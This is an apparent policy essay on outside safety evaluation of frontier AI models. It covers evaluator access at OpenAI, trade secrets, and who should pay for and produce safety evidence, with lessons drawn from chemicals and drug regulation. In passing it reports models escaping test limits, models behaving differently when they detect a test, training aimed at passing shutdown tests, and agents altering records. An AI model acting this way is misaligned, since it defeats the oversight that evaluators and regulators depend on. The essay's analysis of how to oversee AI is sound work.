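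An engineer at a large company may have no access to the weights of a model that another team is training, so "employee-like" access could never have meant unlimited access. METR suggested a more useful standard in October. According to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including to training code. The first phase falls short of that standard, at least for METR, because the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. OpenAI defends itself mainly by pointing to what it will do later.

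The limits on talking to staff could matter most in practice. Before the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that their leaders did not understand, and an assessor who met only approved employees might never have met those staff. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's list approaches its researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter someone worried about the company's conduct.

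Staff may have another reason to keep quiet. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says the company told him that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any trade secrets. The public can't tell who is right. But employees who talk to an assessor will know about the case, and they may say less because of it, even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate.

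### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Evaluators who work inside one company could carry its methods to another, deliberately or not. A competitor might use raw reasoning text to train a similar model, which is probably part of why OpenAI limited the quotations in the METR and Redwood report. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

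Banning evaluation organisations from working with more than one company would prevent them from comparing companies' models. The UK institute could show how quickly the whole field was advancing because it tested rival companies' models on the same tasks. Because so few organisations are qualified, a strict ban would also leave some developers without an evaluator. It would make more sense to restrict individuals, with a gap before they move to a rival, so that the organisation could still compare companies. OpenAI says it is working out such "cool-off periods" with its assessors.

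Security is a better reason for controlling how outsiders work than for keeping them out. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the intended limits of their cybersecurity tests, in some cases with safeguards deliberately lowered. Outsiders can lose control of a model, but an incident involving Hugging Face showed that OpenAI can too. OpenAI now expects embedded assessors to meet at least the security standards it sets for its own employees and to work in its offices on its devices. Where direct access might expose a model's weights or architecture, OpenAI may have its own researchers run the analysis with the assessor. This protects the weights but requires assessors to trust the people whose work they are checking.

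OpenAI cites staff privacy as one reason for keeping conversations off the record. Privacy is also a fair objection to opening all of Slack to assessors, since employees may discuss their health or complain about their colleagues there. Assessors could instead search only the channels about the model they are testing, but they would still need a way to check that the company had not moved awkward conversations elsewhere.

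Evaluators answer that secrecy is a reason for outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 report by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, accepts that much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes experts to interpret. It argues that publishing more documents therefore cannot settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, and that outside auditors need deep and secure access to what the company can't publish.

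Under this argument, what an evaluator may see is a separate question from what it may publish, though negotiators tend to treat them as one question. A trade secret is a good reason to keep a passage out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement or a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy. OpenAI partly accepts this, since its board committee will get the full reports.

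The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access to data, logs and documents as an employee, so that they can do their work even if a developer tries to hide unfavourable information. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. A good result in a test of whether a model will let people shut it down means much less if the company trained the model to pass that particular test. An outsider can find that out only from the training data, which companies are reluctant to show.

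OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not withhold data simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may have trouble telling whether OpenAI keeps the promise, because the company can still cite security, intellectual property or technical difficulty as a reason to withhold data, and Apollo can't inspect what it doesn't receive. California's law lets a developer remove trade secrets from published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. If a contract applied the same rule to information withheld from evaluators, someone could at least check the reasons afterwards.

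More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Evaluators have difficulty negotiating these terms because a company that dislikes their demands can choose another evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

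### Which remedy fits which problem

A legislator or an evaluator has to know which problem a proposed right is supposed to solve. Better publication terms would not have helped METR and Redwood read 1,300 transcripts in six days, and no amount of time on site would let Apollo learn how a model behaves when it is certain that nobody is testing it.

| Problem | Remedy | Where it exists or has been proposed | What it leaves unsolved |
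|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows something and has not told the regulator | Duties to disclose, deadlines for reporting incidents, protection for employees who speak up | Article 91, SB 53, the RAISE Act | Tests that nobody has run |
| Outsiders do not know whether a result exists | A register of tests, which developers fill in when they begin each one | Implied by the economics of disclosure, but not part of OpenAI's November terms | Results that the developer can call inconclusive |
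| The developer has records that nobody has examined | A duty to search them, or access for evaluators with enough time and computing power | In part, the METR and Redwood investigation | Records that agents have altered or that the company did not keep |
| A useful test exists, but only the developer can run it or allow it | A right for regulators or their chosen evaluators to test the model | Article 92, and for signatories the Code of Practice | The shortage of skilled evaluators |
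| No available test would settle the question | Research into better tests, with access to frontier models for the researchers | In part, Goodfire's work on model internals | What the developer may do in the meantime |

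## Who can produce safety evidence most cheaply

A regulator with the right to test a model must still decide who should do the testing. It could order the developer to run a test and report the result, or to let someone else run it. Under Bentham's principle, the regulator should choose whichever arrangement produces reliable evidence at the lower total cost, including losses from wrong answers.

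If the developer produces the evidence, the total cost is the cost of the test, the cost of having others check it, and the expected loss from conclusions that lean the developer's way. An expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Even an honest developer can cause such a loss by choosing a test that misses some dangers. If an outsider produces the evidence, the total cost is the cost of the test, the cost of safely giving the outsider access to the model, and the expected loss from mistakes that someone who knew the model better would have avoided.

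### Three invented cases

The costs in this table are invented and only show how the comparison works.

| Question | Who knows the answer | Developer: test + checking + bias | Outsider: test + access + inexperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the safeguards fail in six months of use inside the company? | The developer, which has counted | 0.2 + 1 + 2 = 3.2 | 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 |
| Could the model guide a novice through making a virus, once retrained to stop refusing? | Nobody yet | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
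| How would the model act in a dangerous situation that it was certain was real? | Nobody, and no test would show it | – | – |

The developer should clearly supply the count of safeguard failures, because it can hand the count over with almost no effort, while an outsider would have to work through six months of raw records. The expected loss from bias would have to rise from 2 to 7.8 before using an outsider became as efficient.

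The outsider should run the virus test because its total cost is slightly lower. The developer can run the test for less (4 against 5), but it would also decide how hard to try and when to stop, so the expected loss from bias is larger than for a count it has already made. The outsider's total is 6 plus the cost of access, so the developer becomes cheaper once access costs more than 3. It would also be cheaper if better checking, at no extra cost, cut the loss from bias to below 3.

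The principle can't be used to choose between the developer and the outsider on the last question, because neither could answer it at any price. The regulator has to decide what to do without an answer.

The size of the possible harm can matter more than the price of the test. Suppose the bias figure of 4 in the virus test comes from a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a model that would do 200 of harm. The inexperience figure of 1 comes from a 0.5% chance of the same mistake, and half the cost of access comes from a 0.5% chance of a leak that does equal harm. If the harm is 2,000 instead, the developer's total rises to 4 + 1 + 40 = 45 and the outsider's to 5 + 11 + 10 = 26, a gap of 19, while the test prices differ by only 1. For catastrophic risks, the cheapest producer is mostly the one least likely to be wrong or to cause a leak, and those chances are much harder to estimate than a testing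 budget.

### Costs that a refusal creates

Suppose the developer refuses to let anyone else run the virus test. An outsider might have to wait for a public release, guess from the model's ordinary answers or go to court, which might raise the cost of access from 2 to 10. The outsider's total would then be 16, against the developer's 9. A regulator that looked only at these totals would leave the test to the developer because the developer had refused access to everyone else.

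An order to give access would bring the cost back to about 2, plus the cost of enforcing the order. An advantage gained by refusing access therefore cannot by itself justify leaving the test to the developer. The comparison should count only the costs that remain when the developer cooperates, such as staff time, secure rooms and the risk of a leak. If these come to more than 3, the developer should run the test, and an order would not change that.

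*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004), a study of why American environmental law produces so little information, describes how polluters and manufacturers that expect bad news can make other people's research more expensive by withholding what the researchers need. The companies gain as long as obstruction costs them less than publication would. Trade secret law lets them keep the contents of their products and waste private, and inspectors generally need their consent or a warrant to enter their property. Officials outside a large plant may be able to show that it pollutes more than it reports, but they usually can't tell which part of the plant is responsible. An evaluator with black-box access has a similar problem when a model misbehaves because of something in its training.

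Wagner distinguishes having better information from having better access to it. She doubts that the difference matters to economic analysis, but thinks it matters in law because what a company already has in its files may come out in court. The difference does matter economically when a regulator is choosing who can produce evidence most cheaply. An order can lower an outsider's cost of access, but it can't make it cheaper to repeat a finished test than to ask for the result.

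Wagner also describes a case in which outsiders found the answer quickly because no company controlled access to the evidence. In 1980 the US Center for Disease Control linked toxic shock syndrome to tampons and asked the manufacturers for their safety research, but they supplied almost none. The agency ran a second study and identified the cause within three to four weeks. Johnson & Johnson, one of the manufacturers, had received 150 fairly serious complaints in about five years but had never studied whether tampons were connected with infection. Unlike an unreleased closed model, the patients were available for the agency to study without the manufacturers' permission.

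### Three arguments for leaving the tests to developers

A developer may say that safety testing is a by-product of its ordinary work, since it already has the model running, the tools set up and staff who know the model's quirks. Wagner accepts a version of this argument for chemicals, because a manufacturer can test a product early, then change or drop it before spending money on selling it. She cites 1971 research on chemical products, which found that more than 70% of development time came after the company had settled on a product and before it went on sale. A frontier developer can likewise test intermediate versions during training and change course, which an outsider who first sees the finished model cannot do.

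This is a good argument for requiring developers to test early, but it doesn't show that they should be the only testers. If a test is a by-product, the developer will soon have the result and can hand it over cheaply, as with the count of safeguard failures. But many safety tests are not by-products, because the company has no commercial reason to run them. An embedded evaluator could also test intermediate versions.

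Security is a more serious objection, because a leak could do as much harm as a bad test. But developers already accept some of this risk to sell their models. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use an ordinary programming interface to work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data or train a copy from its answers. The relevant question is how much risk evaluators add to the risk from customers, which may be little for grey-box access and a lot for a copy of the weights.

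Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors, though they would then depend on the summary. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and specialists who try to break into their systems. If these precautions push the cost of access for the virus test above 3, the regulator could ask for shallower access and pay for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that this trade works for only some questions.

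A regulator should also be careful about counting a developer's whole loss from a leak as a loss to society. If a rival learns a training method, the rival gains part of what the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does, although frequent leaks would discourage research. If a criminal steals the weights of a model that can help make weapons, there is no gain that a regulator should subtract from the loss.

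Developers can also argue that only they can retrain or alter a model. For ordinary retraining, this advantage comes mostly from controlling access. Researchers retrain open-weight models without the makers' help, and the developer of a closed model could let an evaluator upload data and retrain a copy without handing over the weights. The argument is much stronger when a test requires a new training run, for example to see how a model behaves when certain virology papers are left out of its training data, because an outsider would need enormous computing power to do this at the scale of a frontier model.

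Even then, the developer need not control the whole test. Suppose an evaluator designs the virus test, the developer's staff run it and the evaluator reads the raw results. The test still costs 4. Checking might cost 2 instead of 1, and the expected loss from bias might fall from 4 to 1. The total would be 7, less than if either the developer or the outsider did everything alone. Because only the developer can repair a model that fails, it should get the result promptly, but that has little to do with who should design the test.

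### Who pays, and who loses when evidence is missing

The party that runs a test does not have to pay for it. Wagner argues that the cost of finding out about a harm is one of the costs that a risky activity imposes on other people. A complete account would include the harm and the costs of measuring it and acting on it, minus any benefits to others, but regulators and economists usually count only the harm. Wagner would charge the company for the research too, partly because the company could then better judge whether the product was worth making. For instance, a company might withdraw a barely profitable pesticide if it had to pay for more tests.

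This reasoning applies even if the developer knows nothing about the danger, because its activity is still the reason for the research. It also applies when outsiders do the research. But an evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for new ways of paying auditors that reduce this dependence. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from developers and choose the evaluators itself.

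The first company to need a new test should not have to pay the full cost of developing it. American pesticide law makes competitors share the cost of safety data that also apply to their products. The UK institute's simulated company network took five months to build and can test any developer's model, so an industry-wide fee would be a fairer way to fund such work. In *Framing Rules*, an article on how environmental law can bring out missing information, Karkkainen (2008) proposes that a central agency produce information where concentrated expertise makes this cheaper. A government institute could build the tests even if developers ran many of them.

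A rule about who loses can also bring out evidence. Wagner quotes Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who in 1989 defined *penalty defaults* as rules "purposefully set at what the parties would not want" so that the parties reveal information. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals, works roughly like this. A business that exposes people to a listed chemical must warn them or risk penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. It can never be sure that a warning about pollution has reached everyone, but it does not have to warn anyone if exposure is below a level the state considers safe, so it has a reason to produce evidence that exposure is that low.

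Businesses stood to lose without a decision, so they wanted the state to set these levels and sent it large amounts of data, though the state still did much of the work. According to Karkkainen, California set levels for nearly 300 chemicals within a few months, much faster than federal agencies did, and by 1997 nobody had challenged one in court. But the law covers only chemicals the state already knows to be dangerous, so it gives a manufacturer no reason to investigate a chemical that nobody suspects, and some reason not to.

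For frontier AI, who loses when evidence is missing should depend on why it is missing. A developer that refuses access or does not run a required test should lose, because otherwise it would gain by refusing. If the regulator cannot find a qualified evaluator, keeping the model off the market indefinitely would punish the developer for something it may be unable to fix. It would be fairer for the regulator to set a deadline and then decide on the available evidence. If nobody could have produced the evidence, the decision depends on the possible harm and on whether waiting would help.

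### Reasons that do not depend on what the developer knows

A developer that controls access to its model can decide whether safety evidence will exist. That is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, even if it does not know what a test would show. Similarly, when a hospital destroys records that a patient needs for her case, courts may require the hospital to prove that it did not cause her injury. This reason for placing the burden on the developer no longer applies once it gives evaluators all the access they need.

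A developer also creates the risk. Wagner cites *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which a California court required each of two hunters to prove that he had not injured a man's eye. Wagner says this was partly because the hunters had better information, but both had fired towards the man at about the same time, and neither could easily have known whose shot had hit him. Both had been careless, so it was fairer to hold them liable despite the doubt than to leave him without compensation. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution is less to blame than the hunters were. Creating a risk is a strong reason to make a developer pay for research, but a weaker reason to rule against it whenever the research is inconclusive.

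Developers can usually delay a release while someone runs a test. Suppose a month's delay loses the company and its customers 5 units of value, and the test has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise do 1,000 units of harm. Waiting prevents an expected 10 units of harm, more than the delay loses, even if the developer has no idea what the test will show. The benefit is smaller if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, and there is none if nobody has a test to run.

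Finally, a developer has a reason to look for safety evidence if it would lose without it. Wagner draws on the law professor Mary Lyndon to explain why manufacturers otherwise prefer not to know about long-term dangers. Safety tests are expensive and rarely show that a product is completely safe. Customers seldom pay more for a product that is claimed to be safe because they can't easily check the claim, but a bad test result still hurts the manufacturer. In the United States, an injured person also usually has to prove what caused the injury, which is harder if the manufacturer never studied whether its product could cause it.

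A.H. Robins put off collecting safety data on the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that led to many injury claims. When the device had been on sale for almost three years, the company's own project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how conditions in the womb affected it. Ignorance can also hurt a company whose product is safe. Merrell Dow did little testing of its morning sickness drug Bendectin and lost some early lawsuits over birth defects, though later research found little or no sign that the drug caused them.

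A burden of persuasion gives a developer a reason to test, but the test may be weak. Of the four reasons, this one also depends most on there being a useful test, since an incentive to investigate does little if there is no way to investigate.

### Chemicals: when a regulator needs evidence to ask for evidence

The United States and the European Union have taken opposite approaches to untested chemicals. In the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, Congress declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing safety data. But until Congress amended the Act in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests. The EPA often had no such evidence for untested chemicals, a problem Wagner calls a "vicious circle of ignorance".

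Of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, the agency had required tests of fewer than 200, or about 0.3%, according to GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. Under a voluntary programme, companies agreed to supply data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals, but more than 200 others had no company willing to do so.

Regulators of new chemicals had the same problem. The GAO reported in 2005 that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily, so the EPA estimated their toxicity from chemicals with similar molecules. According to Wagner, the agency partly solved this problem by listing 45 families of suspect chemicals and requiring tests of new members. An AI regulator could do something similar by requiring tests of any model that used more than a certain amount of computing power or scored high enough on a general benchmark.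 It would not first need to prove that the particular model was dangerous.

In the late 1990s, by every count, many of the most widely produced chemicals lacked basic safety data. An environmental group put the share at 71%, the EPA put it at roughly half, and even the industry's own association put it at a third. The methods differed, so bias may not explain the gap, but the environmental group and the industry each produced a figure that favoured its own position.

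The European Commission faces a milder version of the American problem, because it also has to meet conditions before it can evaluate a model. It can evaluate one if the developer's documents are inadequate, without showing that the model is probably dangerous. Still, a developer might delay an evaluation if its documents looked adequate but covered the wrong things.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in June 2007. Its Article 5, titled *No data, no market*, bans companies from making or selling unregistered substances where registration is required. According to the preamble, reproduced on reachonline.eu, companies should generate data on their substances, assess the risks and submit a dossier. GAO's 2009 statement *Chemical Regulation* contrasts this with the United States, where companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year without having to test whether they were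 toxic.

REACH treats the burden of production differently from the burden of persuasion. Most companies only have to supply data to register a substance, and may then sell it. For the most worrying substances, such as those that cause cancer, a company may need to show that it controls the risks adequately and that the benefits outweigh any that remain. A similar rule for AI could require test results for every frontier model and require affirmative safety only for models with worrying results. That would be easier to meet than affirmative safety for all models, but it would miss any danger that the required tests could not detect.

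Karkkainen thinks REACH removes a company's reason for "willful blindness", because a company without adequate data may lose the right to sell. Writing in 2008, a year after the regulation took effect, he also foresaw two problems. The European Chemicals Agency might receive too many dossiers and either fall behind or check them superficially. And after a single review, nobody would have much reason to keep investigating a substance.

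There are far fewer frontier models than chemicals, so a backlog of applications is less likely. But a single model can produce more material than a team of evaluators can read, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. One-off reviews would be a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, since companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. A safety result from January would then lapse if the company gave the model new tools in February.

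A reporting duty can also reveal how little companies know. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. The first totals reportedly shocked some company executives, who had never added up the releases because nobody had asked them to. Reported releases later fell by roughly half. Companies didn't need to know more than regulators beforehand to comply, because they could find out what they had released at a fairly modest cost.

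The reports varied in quality. The law let companies submit reasonable estimates unless another rule required them to measure. Wagner cites an EPA study of the 1996 reports, which found that companies used monitoring data for fewer than 20% of their estimates and usually relied on purchase or stock records. Some figures for air pollution and waste sent elsewhere were as little as half the true amount. A rule requiring developers to report how often their agents broke out of tests would also need a standard way to count, or companies that searched carefully would look worse than those that did not. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* is more pessimistic, arguing that rules of this kind often produce too much of the wrong information.

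### Drugs: companies run the trials and the regulator checks the data

A drug company may have good reasons to think that a new drug is safe and works, but it cannot know until it has tested the drug on people. It must produce that evidence to get approval, without which it may not sell the drug, so it runs and pays for the trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, examines the raw data as well as the company's conclusions. This is close to the version of the virus test in which the developer's staff do the work and an outsider reads the results.

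Checking raw data mainly catches mistakes or bias in a company's analysis of a trial. It can't reveal much about patients the company never included or effects it never measured, so the trial's design matters too. Similarly, a regulator that read every transcript from a weak test of a frontier model could still miss what a stronger test would have found.

Drug testing is expensive and leaves much unknown. Wagner cites an early 1990s estimate that testing a single drug cost $231 million. She also cites a study which found that 20% of new drugs turned out, within 25 years, to have serious or life-threatening effects that were "unknown or undisclosed" when the FDA approved them. That phrase covers both effects that companies knew about, which better disclosure could have revealed, and effects they didn't know about, which only bigger, longer or different trials could have revealed.

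| | Who produces the evidence | Who pays | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals, before 2016 | Companies if the EPA can justify an order, otherwise EPA estimates | Companies for tests they run, the EPA for the work of getting data | The chemical can usually stay on sale |
| Chemicals under REACH | The company | The company | The company may not sell the chemical |
| US drugs | The company, with the FDA checking raw data | Mostly the company | The drug does not get approval |
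| Virus test run by an outsider, with a fee on developers | An evaluator whom the regulator chooses | Developers | The developer waits if it caused the gap |

The FDA has an advantage over an AI regulator because a drug has the same chemical effect whether or not the patient is in a trial, whereas a model may detect a test and behave differently. Drug regulation is therefore a better guide to testing what an AI model can do when evaluators push it hard than to testing how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Neither drug nor chemicals law shows how to test that behaviour.

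### When nobody can produce the evidence

Critics can object that affirmative safety amounts to a ban if no developer can produce the evidence. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident that a model's biological weapons risk is 1 in 1,000,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000. To approve the model, the regulator would need enough evidence to lower that 10% to about 0.9%, and current tests may be unable to provide it however much the developer spends.

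Wasil and colleagues, who count poor understanding as a risk in itself, largely accept this consequence. They strongly agree with a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage those risks sufficiently. A ban of this kind would last only until the evidence was available, and it would cover only advanced systems that could do very serious harm, so most AI products would stay on the market.

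They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen unexpected damage on earlier flights that ended safely. Feynman argued that those flights didn't guarantee the next one would be safe unless the engineers completely understood the damage. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't replace missing safety evidence with a few months of use in which nothing terrible happened.

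This is a reasonable answer, but someone still has to decide how to treat a model whose risk is unknown. NIST's principle is about systems that present unacceptable risks, and a developer that can't prove its model's risk is below 1 in 100,000 may still have a model with a much lower risk. With the figures above, a ban looks sensible if the harm could be a pandemic, because the 10% chance of a high risk accounts for most of the average risk. If the harm would cost a few companies some money, the same doubt would be a poor reason to stop a useful product.

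Another problem with the objection is that developers can change their models. American federal agencies must write a long environmental study for any project with significant effects, which usually costs several million dollars and takes from 18 months to three years. Karkkainen reports that agencies complete only about 250 of these studies a year, compared with some 50,000 shorter assessments, and that they often avoid the full study by redesigning projects to do less damage. Similarly, a developer that could not show that its model was safe with dangerous virology in its training data might leave that material out, which would make safety easier to prove. This would be harder for hacking, because a model that is good at writing software is likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

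Regulators can also ask developers for specific evidence that they can produce. For new pesticides, the EPA has a basic list of more than 100 studies, so a manufacturer at least knows what it must do. A similar list for frontier models could include retraining tests, full records of failed attempts and a search for past incidents. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, and developers would learn to prepare for the list. The regulator would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, but it would do so after someone had run the available tests.

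If that doubt is so great that the regulator refuses permission, someone also needs to work on improving the test. The developer has a commercial reason to help, because it cannot sell the model until a better test exists. But a test that developers design to get their own models approved would bring back the problem of bias. A fee on all developers could pay independent researchers to work on the test, with access to the models awaiting approval.
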